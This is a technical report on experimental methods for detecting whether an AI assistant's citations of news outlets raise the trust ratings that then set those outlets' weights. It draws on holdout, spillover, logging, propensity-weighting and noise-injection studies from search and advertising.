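Google ran a shorter test that was more closely related to news. *EU 2025 Report on the value of news content* (Liu, 2025) describes how the company removed 13,409 news domains from Search, Discover and Google News for 1% of users in eight EU countries, while another 1% saw normal results. The test ran from November 2024 to January 2025, and the groups stayed fixed for 78 days. Google first ran a placebo test for four and a half months, showing both groups the same product to check that they behaved alike.

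Daily users of web search fell by 0.77%, and daily users of Discover fell by 5.47%. Google found no significant change in its total ad revenue. The company had a stake in that result, since it ran the test to inform negotiations over payments to publishers.

Neither study measured trust in news outlets, but Google could have done so by adding a survey. For 11 weeks, it had kept a random group of people from seeing thousands of outlets in its search results. Asking this group and the comparison group how much they trusted those outlets would have shown whether visibility in search affects trust.

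Even 11 weeks may be too short. The effect on Discover was still growing when Google ended the test, and a curve fitted to the data projected an eventual loss of 7.3%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also mention a 21-month experiment at the music service Pandora, in which listeners were three times as sensitive to the number of ads as a one-month test would have suggested. Opinions of newspapers may change more slowly than listening habits, so a null result after three months would not rule out a loop.

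### Lasting opinions and immediate reactions

People sometimes react to a change and then get used to it. Microsoft tested replacing the Outlook.com button on its news homepage with one for the Mail app, and clicks on the button rose by 28%. Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty and Primacy*, report that the increase shrank rapidly from day to day. They think people first clicked out of habit or confusion and then learned what the new button did.

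Source ratings could contain a similar immediate reaction. Someone who saw A cited ten minutes before the survey may rate it higher than they would a month later. Both this temporary increase and a lasting one would raise A's weight, but only the lasting one would remain if the model stopped citing A.

In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang explain two ways Google's search-ads team separated lasting effects from immediate reactions. The first is a *post-period*. After the main test, both groups receive the same version of the product, so any remaining difference must come from what they saw earlier. If both groups got answers without named sources for a week and the gap in A's rating fell from 4 points to 3.5, then 3.5 points would be lasting and the other half point would be an immediate reaction. Giving both groups cited answers would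 work less well, because the holdout would begin to catch up.

A post-period gives results only after the test ends. The second method gives them during the test by adding a group that changes every day. Hohnhold and colleagues call it a *cookie-cookie-day* comparison because they identified people by browser cookies. To apply it to citations, the operator would pick a fresh random sample of ordinary users each day, give them answers without named sources for that day only, and survey them. That day, these users have the same experience as the holdout, but they have seen citations on every other day. If they rate A at 65.5 and the holdout rates it at 62, the 3.5-point difference comes from their different histories. The exposed group's rating of 66 is another half point higher, which is the immediate reaction to seeing citations that day.

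In *Focus on the Long-Term*, Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) applied these methods to people's willingness to click on Google's search ads. After each of ten changes to the ads system, willingness moved gradually toward a new level along a roughly exponential curve. An operator could fit such a curve to a series of trust surveys to estimate where the gap would end up. The researchers also found that willingness changed because of the quality of the ads people had already seen or clicked, and Google halved the number of ads in its mobile search as a result. Trust in a cited outlet might likewise depend on the quality of the cited articles and the answers that cite them.

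Personalization biases the daily comparison, as Evan Munro and colleagues have shown. The method assumes that two people who get the same version of the product on the same day have the same experience, but an assistant with a memory has stored different information about each of them. An ordinary user may have asked follow-up questions about articles from A, and the assistant may now use A's reporting more often for that user, even in an answer that names no sources. The difference between the groups then reflects what the system has stored about its users as well as what the users have learned about A. Switching off the memory for both groups on the day of the survey would remove much of this bias.

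Sadeghi and colleagues propose a method that needs no daily group. It takes the gap between the groups at the end of the test and subtracts the gap in the first period, before anyone has had time to learn. If A's gap was half a point in the first week and four points at the end of the year, the lasting effect is again 3.5 points. This assumes that the immediate reaction stays the same size all year. If the final survey falls in an election campaign, a familiar name on the screen may count for more, and the method would then include that increase in the lasting effect.

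When people join a test at different times, the analyst can make many such comparisons and combine them. Simionato, Tonon and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing*, give more weight to the more precise comparisons. In simulations based on the clicks of 41,768 users, their method gave confidence intervals half as wide as those from the daily comparison and about a third as wide as those from Sadeghi and colleagues' method.

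### When the model's influence reaches the holdout

People in the holdout still talk to people who use the model, and they read journalists who use it. Through such *spillover*, the model can change their opinion of A without ever showing them a citation. The gap between the groups then understates the effect. If the holdout receives a share s of it,

true effect = observed gap/(1 − s)

If a quarter of the model's effect reaches the holdout (s = 0.25), a gap of 4 points means a true effect of 4/0.75 = 5.3 points. Only 0.7 points of A's 6-point rise would be intrinsic drift, and the model would have caused two thirds of the holdout's 2-point rise. If s were 0.5, the true effect would be 8 points, and A's rating would have fallen by 2 points without the model. A modest error in estimating s can therefore change the conclusion about whether the outlet's rating would have risen or fallen without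 the model.

The operator can't estimate s from the holdout's ratings alone, but it can do so by randomizing whole towns, holding out a tenth of the users in some and everybody in others. Suppose A's rating rises to 62 among the held-out users in the first set of towns, but only to 60.7 in the second. The 1.3-point difference is spillover from exposed neighbors, and the full effect is 66 − 60.7 = 5.3 points.

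Such *cluster randomization* needs more people, because neighbors tend to change their minds together. The variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of raters in each community and ρ is the correlation between their changes in rating. With 100 towns, 200 raters in each and a correlation of just 0.01, the factor is about 3. If the operator held out half of the towns, the smallest detectable effect would be 1.4 points, compared with 0.8 if the same number of people were randomized individually.

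Communities also have to be fairly separate. National television reaches every town, so comparing towns would capture the effect of what people hear from their neighbors but miss the effect of what they hear from a presenter who uses the model. Language regions or whole countries would be better separated, but there are few of them, and their news differs.

Effects can also leak between countries. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes a large recommender system that promoted recently published content in some countries but not others. Among the countries without the promotion, engagement with new content was higher where users' tastes overlapped more with those of users in the countries that had it. The researchers caution that this before-and-after comparison is not rigorous proof of leakage.

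People in the holdout also use rival assistants. When Google removed news from Search, some people searched for "google news" and looked for it there. Someone who stops seeing sources in one assistant may similarly open another, which may cite the same outlets. The gap between the groups still measures what this model adds alongside its rivals, but it understates the overall effect of AI citations on trust. The survey should therefore ask both groups which other assistants they use. The analyst should not simply drop the people who use rivals, because they may differ between the groups in ways that random assignment had ruled out. It is safer to compare everyone by their original group and then correct for the difference in exposure, as with spillover.

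### A loop inside the experiment

In the experiment that Brennan and colleagues studied, the influence passed through the recommender, not from person to person. The recommender learned from both groups at once, so when people in the treated countries watched new videos or read new articles, it learned which ones were appealing and recommended them elsewhere. Brennan and colleagues call the resulting error *symbiosis bias*, because each version of the algorithm benefits from data the other gathered.

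A trust test can have the same problem if both groups' ratings feed the same weights. With half of the raters in each group, A's combined rating would be (66 + 62)/2 = 64. The model would then cite A less often than if everyone had been exposed and A's rating were 66, so the test would understate the effect of a full launch. With a 10% holdout, the combined rating would be 65.6, so the bias would be small.

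One remedy is to calculate the exposed group's weights from that group's ratings only. Brennan and colleagues tested this design, called *data diversion*, in simulations with 100 users and 1,000 items. They compared it with cluster randomization and with a design that divides both users and items between the algorithms. In the worst cases, an ordinary experiment overstated how often people took up recommendations by nearly a factor of ten. All three designs reduced the bias in the main comparison, and clustering reduced it least. But the other two introduced new errors, because algorithms perform worse with less data or fewer items. That drawback should matter little for trust weights, since an average over 18,000 raters is precise enough without the holdout's ratings.

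A feedback loop can also distort the results of an experiment that randomizes items instead of people. *Seller-Side Experiments under Interference Induced by Feedback Loops in Two-Sided Platforms* (Zhu, Cai and colleagues, 2024) describes a test at Tencent, the Chinese technology company. Its advertising system raises an ad's score during the day if the ad does better than predicted and lowers it if the ad does worse. Tencent tested smaller corrections, which had looked better in simulations, but spending on the ads with smaller corrections was 23% lower than on the ads with the original ones (95% interval 12 to 34%).

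Zhu and colleagues attribute the loss to the loop. The two sets of ads built up different histories during the day, and these histories changed the scores that decided which ads appeared next. The researchers also suggest applying the same rule to both sets and checking whether their average corrections stay alike. At Tencent, the averages were nearly identical in the morning but clearly lower for the ads in the treatment group by the end of the day. An operator testing two ways of weighting sources on two sets of outlets could run this check whenever new ratings arrive.

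### People who leave and outlets that adapt

People in the holdout get a different product, and if they like it less, more of them may stop using it. Suppose a fifth of the holdout leaves during the year. Those who leave were losing trust in the news generally and would have lowered their ratings of A by two points, while those who stay raise theirs by three. The average change across the whole holdout is 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 2 = 2 points, but a survey inside the product reaches only the people who stayed. The survey would show a gap of three points instead of four.

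Simionato and colleagues simulated a streaming service that inserts extra ads. Ad clicks rose in the first week, and the long-run effect on users who stayed was close to zero. But so many users left that the total value of the clicks fell, and an analyst who looked only at active users would have missed the harm.

The operator should compare how many people leave each group and email the final survey to everyone who took the first one, including those who left. Equal numbers are reassuring but not conclusive, because people could leave the two groups for different reasons. In slides on the Facebook study, *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Collis, Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that the two groups had been on Facebook for similar lengths of time and take this as a sign that uneven dropout was not a concern. A trust survey can check more directly by comparing the initial ratings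 of A among the people who stayed in each group.

Some people change groups without meaning to. Google used a browser cookie to identify users who had not logged in, so anyone who cleared their cookies counted as a new user and might be put in a different group. When Liu looked only at cookies and accounts older than the experiment, the fall in daily search users was 0.97% instead of 0.77%. Assigning people by account reduces this problem but doesn't solve it for people with more than one account.

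Outlets can also respond to the model. If clear summaries at the top of an article attract citations, A may start to write them, and readers in both groups may like A better for it. If this adds one point to each group's rating, the point cancels out in the subtraction and is counted as one of the two points of intrinsic drift, even though A would not have changed its articles without the model. Hohnhold and colleagues similarly warn that, in advertising, experiments on users can't capture how publishers react.

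A larger holdout does not fix this. The operator could compare countries if A published a different edition in each, or it could randomize sources instead of people. Otherwise, it should describe the holdout's two points as the drift that would have happened among people without the citations, with the model still in existence.

### The cost to people in the holdout

Held-out people who don't see named sources can't easily check an answer or find the full article. Showing them sources in a neutral order does less harm, but if the trust weights steer the model toward more reliable outlets, the holdout will see worse sources for a year. People may also object to taking part without knowing. Facebook's users didn't know which group they were in, so that knowledge couldn't influence their answers, but they also couldn't refuse.

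Medical risk scores have the same problem, with higher stakes. Hospitals use them to decide whom to treat, and successful treatment then makes high-risk patients look safer in the data used to fit the next score. In *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022) propose treating a random group of patients without using the score and fitting the next score to that group alone. They argue that this can be the more ethical choice because it limits the harm to the holdout group, while a score fitted to distorted data would be wrong for everybody.

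A citation system could likewise use its holdout's ratings to set next year's weights, as well as to measure drift. A's weight would then be based on 62 instead of 66. The model's direct influence on its users would no longer feed back into its choice of sources, though its influence through spillover still would. With 2,000 raters and a standard deviation of 20 points, A's average would have a standard error of about 0.45 points, which is precise enough for most purposes.

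To choose the size of the holdout, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues add up the costs to both groups. For N people in total, of whom n are in the holdout, the total cost is

k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n)

Here k₁ is the loss to each person in the holdout, and k₂(n) is the loss to each other person when the score is based on data from n people. k₂(n) falls as n grows because more data make the score better, but each additional person helps less than the one before. For example, if k₁ is 1 and k₂(n) is 100/n, the best holdout is 10,000 people out of a million, or 1%, and 100,000 people out of 100 million, or 0.1%. The share of people held out therefore shrinks as the product grows.

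Doctors who use the score every day may learn its patterns and apply them to patients in the holdout, which would leak the score's influence into that group. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues suggest that each doctor could treat only one kind of patient, which is another form of cluster randomization. They also warn against using people who received a score but no treatment as the holdout. The equivalent for citations would be using people who happened never to see A cited. These users ask different questions and may have different interests, so the selection problem would return.

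A shorter test would also reduce the burden. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) predicts long-run effects from the early weeks of an experiment, using intermediate measures such as how often people log in. In two experiments on WeChat, each with more than a million users, its predictions had about 60% less bias than those of two simpler methods. The approach requires that the earlier treatment affect later outcomes only through the intermediate measures. For source trust, a natural measure is whether people recognize an outlet's name. But if people also credit or blame a cited outlet for the quality of the answer, recognition will miss that part of the effect. An operator would need at least one full-length holdout to find out how much it misses.

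## What must be logged to know which sources each person was shown?

An operator should log every source the model shows each person, where it appears in the answer, and which other sources the system considered. For people in the holdout, the operator should also log the citations they would have received. An analyst can use this second log to exclude people who would not have been shown outlet A, which makes the holdout comparison considerably more precise. But creating it requires predicting what a language model would have cited, which is harder than predicting which advertisement would have won an auction.

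### From retrieval to click

A source can go through five stages on its way to a reader.

| Stage | What happens | How an operator can record it |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved | The search system finds an article from A | Search log |
| Used | The article changes what the model writes | Only indirectly, such as by removing the article and running the question again |
| Cited | The answer links to A or names it | The answer's text and links |
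| Seen | A's name appears on the reader's screen | The app or web page |
| Clicked | The reader opens the article | The link |

Counting retrieved pages as citations would greatly overstate how often people see some outlets. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared retrieved pages with cited pages in 13,929 answers that 11 models gave to real users' questions in March and April 2025.

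| Models | Median pages in the search log | Median pages cited | Answers that cited nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4o | 2 | 2 | 25% |
| Google's Gemini | 4 | 0 | 92% |
| Perplexity's Sonar | 10 | 5 | 11% |

Strauss and colleagues think OpenAI probably left uncited pages out of GPT-4o's log, which would explain why the model appears to have cited nearly every page it visited. About 7% of its citations led to pages missing from the log, although some of those may have come from its training data. In limited testing, OpenAI's search also listed far more visited sites in the ordinary user interface than in the log. These models are now old, but a vendor's log can still be incomplete in the same way.

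The study counts every page in the log as one the model "consumed". But the log records only which pages were retrieved, so the figures compare retrieval with citation and don't measure whether a page influenced the answer.

The number of pages retrieved also affects how many sources people see. When two models answered the same question, each extra page retrieved was associated with 0.19 to 0.45 extra citations, depending on the model. An operator who makes the model search more widely may therefore show people the names of more outlets without changing any trust weights.

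Even vendors' citation data can mix up the stages. OpenAI's documentation describes a list of cited addresses with the position of each citation in the text. According to xAI's documentation, if a developer switches off citations in the text, the equivalent list may still contain sources that the model came across while searching, and a program that counted the entries would treat those sources as cited. Asking the model is also unreliable. In Agent Ecosystem Testing's *ChatGPT-interpreted vs Raw*, a set of tests by one developer, the model often overstated how many sources it had used.

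People may never see a source that was sent to their phone. The Chinese retailer JD.com sends all the ads for a rotating banner to the phone at once, up to eight, and people who leave early miss the later ones. *Parallel Experimentation in a Competitive Advertising Marketplace* (Lin, Nair and colleagues, 2019) therefore describes its results as the effect of serving an ad, not of seeing it. People can also miss sources that an answer hides behind a button, so the app should record whether A's name was ever on the screen.

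### A record for each answer

The table shows what a record could contain for the question from the beginning on which A narrowly lost to a rival. The probabilities are invented.

| What to record | Example | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of the model, instructions and search index | Those in use on March 3 | Dating changes that have nothing to do with trust |
| Experiment group | Exposed | Comparing the groups |
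| Candidate sources | A, the rival and 18 others | Knowing which sources had a chance |
| Scores and trust weights | A: 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.480; rival: 0.75 × 0.65 = 0.488 | Recalculating the ranking with other weights |
| Probability of citation | A: 20%; rival: 70% | Correcting for unequal chances |
| Sources displayed, with their position | Rival, first link | Knowing what the person could see |
| What the person did | Link on screen, no click | Separating the last two stages |

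Advertising companies already keep similar records. *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods* (Lefortier, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) describes data that Criteo released on 103 million banner ads. For each banner, Criteo recorded the features of every product it could have shown, the products it chose, the probability of that choice, and any clicks.

Stored scores let an analyst replay the ranking. By the end of the year A leads the rival, but with A's old weight in the formula, the rival would still have led. Repeating this for every answer shows how many of A's first places depended on its higher rating. Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, explain that replaying works only if the analyst knows every step between the change and the result. Here the analyst knows how the weight is multiplied into the score, but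 not how the model chooses among the retrieved articles or how the reader reacts to that choice.

The system should log the list of candidate sources before any experiment removes some of them. JD.com saves its queue of ads before dropping those that a person's experiment group rules out. If it saved the queue afterward, the log would omit the ads withheld from the control group, which are the ones the analyst needs to know about.

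The log should also record which outlet took A's place. In an experiment with 16 advertisers and about 22 million users, Lin and colleagues found that the effect of an ad depended on whether its closest competitor was also advertising. For the six campaigns with a clear effect, the competitor's presence changed that effect by 32% to 122%. In a holdout with a neutral source order, another outlet will often take A's place, and the effect on A's rating may depend on which one.

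The experiment group is the easiest item to track. *Designing and Deploying Online Field Experiments* (Bakshy, Eckles and Bernstein, 2014) describes Facebook's PlanOut software, which combines a user's ID with the name of the experiment and turns the result into a number that looks random. The same person always gets the same number in a given experiment, so any server can work out their group without looking it up. JD.com uses a similar method to avoid storing tens of billions of assignments.

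### Ghost ads and the people who would have seen A

Many people in an advertising experiment never see the ad, because they don't visit the right pages or because another ad wins the auction. Their purchases add noise to the comparison but no information about the ad's effect. The platform can easily leave these people out of the treatment group, since it knows who saw the ad, but in the control group it must work out who would have seen it.

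Advertisers used to solve this by showing the control group a charity's ad in the same slots. *Ghost Ads* (Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer, 2016) explains why this method fails on platforms that learn who responds to each ad. In its example, an ad for a sea turtle charity replaces an ad for luxury shoes. The platform learns to show the shoe ad to people who visit fashion sites and the charity ad to people who visit nature sites, so the two audiences are no longer comparable.

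When a shoe company tests its advertising with *ghost ads*, people in the control group see whatever ads they would see if the company were not advertising. The platform also simulates an auction that includes the shoe ad and, if that ad wins, records a ghost ad, which the user never sees. *Counterfactual-based Incrementality Measurement in a Digital Ad-Buying Platform* (Chalasani, Buchalter and colleagues, 2017) describes a simpler design. When the system wins the auction for someone in the control group, it shows a charity's ad instead of the shoe ad and logs a "phantom control impression". But the advertiser must still pay for the slot, so MediaMath, a company that buys ads for clients, assigns people to groups before bidding and bids only for those in the treatment group.

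A citation system can keep a similar log. When someone in the holdout asks a question, the operator also runs the normal model in the background and stores the citations it would have shown. If the holdout gets answers without named sources, the operator may not need a second run. It can remove the names and links from the model's normal answer before displaying it, and log what it removed.

Suppose the log shows that half of the people in each group would receive at least one citation of A during the year. A's rating might then change as follows.

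| | Would receive a citation of A | Would never receive one | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed group | +12 | 0 | +6 |
| Holdout | +4 | 0 | +2 |
| Difference | 8 | 0 | 4 |

The last column contains the earlier holdout result, an average effect of 4 points with a standard error of 0.47. The whole effect comes from the half who would receive a citation of A, for whom it is 8 points. Comparing only those people halves the sample, so the standard error rises to √(400/9,000 + 400/1,000) = 0.67. But the effect doubles, so the ratio of effect to standard error rises from about 8.5 to 12. Without the log, the operator would need twice as many people to get the same ratio.

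An operator without this log could estimate the 8 points by dividing the average effect by the share of people who received a citation, 4/0.5 = 8. Gordon and colleagues report that Facebook can convert its experimental results this way. The division also doubles the standard error, to 0.94, so the ratio of the estimate to its standard error stays at 8.5.

If a share p of people would receive a citation, the log multiplies the ratio by 1/√p. In the median Facebook experiment, 77% of the treatment group saw the ad, so the log would improve the ratio by only 14%. If one person in ten would see A, the log would more than triple the ratio. The log helps most with small outlets, because few people see them cited.

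The holdout is still necessary, even with a perfect record of who saw what, because people who ask the kinds of questions that lead to A were already warming to it. Within the exposed group, those who received a citation of A raised their ratings by 12 points more than the others, but the holdout shows that four of those points would have come without the citations. Chalasani and colleagues write this as

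difference between people who saw it and people who didn't = effect on those who saw it + selection bias

which in this case is 12 = 8 + 4.

People who would never receive a citation of A provide a check. Their ratings of A should change by about the same amount in both groups, as they do in the table. A clear difference would suggest that the log missed some citations, or that the model affected A's reputation in some other way, such as by citing competing sources.

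The analyst has to be more careful with data on who saw a citation, because people in the holdout get answers without sources and have no citation to scroll down to. If the analyst kept only the exposed people who had A's name on their screen, the exposed group would lose its less thorough readers and the holdout would not. Ads are easier, because the control group sees another ad in the same place. Think with Google's *A revolution in measuring ad effectiveness* recommends recording whether an ad was visible, so that analysts can discard people who never saw it. For answers without sources, it is safer to compare everyone who would have received a citation and then divide the difference between the groups by the share of exposed people who saw it. If 80% of exposed people had A's name on their screen, an 8-point difference would mean an effect of 8/0.8 = 10 points on them, assuming that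 the citations had no effect on the rest.

### Reweighting answers the model has already given

If the log contains the probability of each citation, an analyst can also learn something from ordinary answers without a holdout. *Inverse-propensity weighting* gives more weight to readers whose answers contained an unlikely citation. Bottou and colleagues estimate the average result under a different rule as

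(1/n) × [y₁ × P*₁/P₁ + y₂ × P*₂/P₂ + … + yₙ × P*ₙ/Pₙ]

Here y₁ is the first person's rating of A after reading an answer, P₁ is the probability that the system would show them the citations it did, and P*₁ is that probability under the other rule.

Suppose 1,000 people ask about politics and 1,000 about sport, and each person rates source A after one answer. The model cites A in 80% of the answers about politics and 20% of those about sport. People who ask about politics rate A at 70 and people who ask about sport rate it at 50, whether or not the answer cites A, so the true effect of a citation on the rating is zero.

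| | Answer cited A | Answer did not cite A |
|---|---|---|
| People asking about politics | 800 | 200 |
| People asking about sport | 200 | 800 |
| Average rating of A | 66 | 54 |
| Weighted average | 60 | 60 |

The raw averages differ by 12 points only because the model cites A more often to people who already like it. To estimate the average if the model always cited A, the analyst sets P* to 1. The weights are then 1/0.8 = 1.25 for politics and 1/0.2 = 5 for sport, and the weighted average is (800 × 1.25 × 70 + 200 × 5 × 50)/2,000 = 60. The same calculation for a model that never cites A also gives 60, so the estimated effect is correctly zero.

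The method fails if a source had no chance of being cited on a topic. If the model never cited A for sport, the estimate for "always cite A" would be (800 × 1.25 × 70)/2,000 = 35, which is lower than either group's rating. No weighting can correct this, because the data contain no sports fan who saw A cited. Lefortier and colleagues describe a check that would catch the error. The weights should average about 1, but here they average 0.5. Some analysts divide the estimate by the average weight, which would give a more plausible 70, but this figure reflects only the ratings of people who ask about politics.

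Trust weights can easily create such gaps, because a system that retrieves only the five highest-scoring articles gives the sixth no chance of being shown. Bottou and colleagues conclude that the system must choose partly at random while it collects the data. They tested this on 22 million pages of Bing search results. For each page, the system randomly raised or lowered the score that an ad needed for a prominent position. From these data, they estimated what would have happened if the required score had been about 18% lower. Their estimates closely matched results from a separate set of pages where Bing had made that change.

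Very small probabilities also make the estimate unreliable. If A had a 0.1% chance of being cited, one reader who saw the citation would count as a thousand people. Bottou and colleagues drop observations with extreme weights and calculate how much this could change the result. If the possible change is large, more data of the same kind will not help much, and the system needs to show the rare sources more often.

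Weights grow quickly when several choices combine, because their probabilities multiply. In Criteo's data, the inverse of the probability averaged 12 for banners with one product and 3.5 billion for banners with six. Trust in a newspaper may build up over hundreds of answers, but someone who asked just ten questions about sport and saw A cited every time would already have a weight of 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million. Bottou and colleagues avoided this problem by treating every page separately and assuming that users did not change their behavior over time. Inverse-propensity weighting can therefore measure the immediate effect of one citation, but it is poorly suited to effects that take a year to develop.

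### Why language models are harder than ads

Criteo's system calculates a probability for each product before choosing one, but a language model does not calculate the probability that its answer will cite source A. That probability depends on the words the model searches for, the pages it finds and the sentences it writes, so the operator has to estimate it by running the same question many times. If 5 of 20 runs cite A, the estimate is 25%, but the 95% interval runs from about 11% to 47%, so the right weight could be anywhere from about 2 to 9. A source with a true probability of 5% would be missing from all 20 runs more than a third of the time, and the analyst might wrongly conclude that it had no chance of being cited.

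Results can vary widely between runs. In a handful of runs through one of OpenAI's developer interfaces, Agent Ecosystem Testing got between 0 and 20 citations per answer, and for one simple factual question the model skipped the search in two runs out of three. Repeated runs should follow soon after the original question, before the search index changes. They are expensive, but running every hundredth question 20 times would add only about a fifth to the computing cost.

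Randomness also affects the silent run, which shows one answer the model might have given. For the comparison to be fair, the log must pick out the same kinds of people in both groups. It may not do so if the silent run uses a cheaper model or a slightly different search. Johnson and colleagues had a similar problem with websites that sometimes rejected an ad after it had won the auction. Their solution, *predicted ghost ads*, was to run the simulation for both groups and use only its result to select people:

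effect = (difference between the groups among people predicted to see the ad)/(share of those people in the treatment group who really saw it)

Suppose the silent run predicts that certain people will receive a citation of A, and 80% of those in the exposed group do. A difference of 6.4 points then means an effect of 6.4/0.8 = 8 points. When Google predicted which users would see one online retailer's ad, 99.9% of the users it expected to see the ad did, and it missed only 3.2% of those who saw it. A language model's citations will be harder to predict than ad views.

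Later questions also depend on earlier answers. Johnson and colleagues describe platforms that show more of a company's ads to people who visit its website. Some people visit because of the first ad, and a simulation can't identify who in the control group would have done so. Only the first ad is fully comparable between the groups, but it is enough to decide whether someone belongs in the comparison. Comparing people who saw the same number of ads gives biased results.

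The problem is worse for citations, because a holdout usually hides every source. The two groups in an ad experiment have the same experience until the ad first appears, but in a citation experiment they can diverge after the first answer. An exposed reader might ask a follow-up question about an outlet the answer named, while someone in the holdout might ask who reported the story. By the time source A would have come up, their conversations may be quite different, and an assistant with a memory would carry the differences into later ones.

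One solution is a holdout that hides only A, so the two groups have the same experience until A's first citation, but this would require a separate holdout for each outlet. An easier option is to classify people by the questions they asked in the month before the test, when everybody had the same product. This misses people who would first come across A later in the year, but the experiment can't have influenced the classification.

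A summary can also pass on A's reporting without naming A. The log would then contain a retrieved article but no citation, yet the reader might trust A more after later finding the same story there, or might stop visiting A because the summary was enough. If the holdout group gets the same answers with the names removed, this influence is equally strong in both groups and cancels out, so measuring it requires a holdout group without the assistant. An answer can also name A without linking to it, so the operator should search the text for outlets' names as well as record the links.

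### Storage, privacy and outside auditors

Advertising platforms rarely keep such detailed logs. MediaMath can receive hundreds of billions of chances to show an ad a day, which Chalasani and colleagues say could be too many to store in full. Gordon and colleagues estimate that Facebook runs billions of auctions a day, each with hundreds of relevant data points, and doubt that a company could justify the cost of keeping all that data.

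An assistant that gives 100 million answers a day would have a much smaller storage problem. Criteo's data take up 256 gigabytes (35 compressed), or about 2.5 kilobytes per ad before compression. At the same size per answer, the assistant would produce about 90 terabytes a year (12 compressed). The operator could reduce this by keeping every record for people who take the trust survey and a random tenth of the rest, counting each sampled record ten times. Criteo sampled ads that nobody clicked in the same way.

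Privacy is a more serious obstacle. People ask assistants about their health, money and legal troubles, and a record of which newspapers they trust can reveal their politics. The data may also leave the operator's systems. Microsoft warns business customers that its data protection addendum does not apply to what its web search tool sends to Bing.

Most of the analysis doesn't need the text of the questions. For the comparison in the table, the analyst needs each person's group, their two ratings of A, and a yes or no for whether they would have received a citation. For 20,000 people and 300 outlets, the yes-or-no answers would fit in less than one megabyte. The operator could work them out each day and then delete the questions, but then nobody could test a different rule or correct a mistake in the log. Gordon and colleagues had this problem when they added a second method. They had to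 drop some experiments because Facebook limits how long it keeps data, and the individual records were gone.

Outside auditors can collect a model's citations at scale. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) put 11,200 questions to each of ten models within 15 days and collected 112,000 answers with about 1.27 million citations. The study could download only 58% of the cited pages while obeying websites' rules for automated visitors. For some OpenAI models, auditors can also request a list of the sources consulted, but Agent Ecosystem Testing found that this depends on which OpenAI developer interface they use.

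Auditors collect only answers to their own questions this way. They can estimate the probability of a citation by repeating a question, but they can't find out what the model showed a particular person, which experiment group that person was in, or what trust weights applied. To learn what real people see, auditors could pay volunteers to install a browser extension that records the sources on their screens, then survey the volunteers' trust in those outlets. The extension could also hide the sources from a random half of the volunteers, which would give the auditors their own small holdout group.

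Strauss and colleagues propose that all AI companies publish their search records in a common format. Each page would have a fixed code calculated from its address or contents, along with a score for its relevance to the question. Outsiders could then list every page a model retrieved and see which ones it cited, without companies having to release copyrighted text. This would help auditors measure how often models retrieve pages without citing them, but only if the records were complete. A company that leaves uncited pages out of its current logs could leave them out of the published records too, unless an auditor could compare those records with the company's internal ones.

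## Can small random changes to source weights reveal the loop?

Small random changes to source weights can reveal the loop if citations respond to them and the test covers enough sources. The operator raises some sources' weights slightly and lowers others', then checks whether the next ratings moved the same way. Unlike withholding citations from some people, this gives everyone an almost normal product. It also directly estimates the feedback slope, the number of points a source's next rating moves when its weight rises by one point.

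### Adding noise to a prediction

The method comes from work on a search engine. *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, 2013) describes a classifier that predicts whether a search result is news, partly from how often people click it. If the engine features the results with high predictions, people click them more, and the next predictions are higher. Engineers could check for such a loop by switching the feature off, but only if they knew every system that used the predictions, which they may not in a large company.

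Wager and colleagues leave everything running. They add a small random number, the noise, to each prediction and publish only the sum. In the next period, they test whether items with positive noise have higher new predictions than items with negative noise. The estimated slope is

slope = covariance(next prediction, noise)/variance(noise)

A correlation between today's and tomorrow's predictions would not show feedback, because a popular page usually stays popular. But the noise comes from a random-number generator, so it is unrelated to the page, its readers or the news. It can affect the next prediction only if something in the world reacted to the published number. If the noise and the next prediction are correlated too strongly for chance to explain, the cause must be feedback, even if nobody knows how it happened.

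Their first theorem gives the precision. For n items, the standard error of the slope is approximately the standard deviation of the next predictions divided by (standard deviation of the noise × √n). The second theorem improves on this by first using each item's current prediction to forecast its next one. Only the variation that the forecast leaves unexplained then counts:

standard error = leftover variation/(noise × √n)

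In the pilot study, Wager and colleagues took about 100,000 records from the search engine's logs, fitted the classifier to half of them and simulated five periods of feedback in the other half. The feedback came from half a dozen rules that raised some of an item's features when its last prediction was positive. These rules broke the method's assumption that feedback depends only on the last prediction, but the method still recovered the feedback's approximate shape. In further simulations, it accurately fitted six patterns, including one with no feedback. The study therefore shows that the method can find a loop the researchers created, but doesn't show it finding an unknown loop in a live system.

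### Changing the weights of 2,000 sources

To apply the method to source trust, the operator adds noise to every source's weight after one survey and looks at the ratings in the next. Suppose there are 2,000 sources and the noise has a standard deviation of one point, so a source rated 60 typically gets a weight between 59 and 61. After the analyst has used the old ratings to forecast the new ones, the leftover variation is 3 points. The standard error of the slope is

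3/(1 × √2,000) = 0.067

The test has an 80% chance of detecting a slope of 2.8 × 0.067, or about 0.19. If the analyst ignored the old ratings and the sources' new ratings had a standard deviation of 15 points, the slope would have to be about 0.94 for the test to have the same chance of detecting it.

Keeping the leftover variation to 3 points requires a large survey. With 100 ratings of each source and a standard deviation of 20 points between people, each average has a standard error of 2 points. The errors in the two surveys and one point of real change combine to give √(2² + 2² + 1²) = 3. At 100 ratings for each of 2,000 sources, each survey needs 200,000 ratings, such as 20 from each of 10,000 people.

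One point of noise in a source's weight can change which source wins only when the scores are close. On the question from the beginning, A scored 0.480 and its rival scored 0.488. Raising A's weight from 60 to 61 would raise its score to 0.80 × 0.61 = 0.488, which is only enough for a tie.

Every part of the product that uses the ratings should receive the noisy version. *Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* (Chamandy, Muralidharan and Wager, 2015) recommends never giving other engineering teams the original predictions. If the team behind a news homepage used the original trust ratings, for example, the test would miss any feedback through that page.

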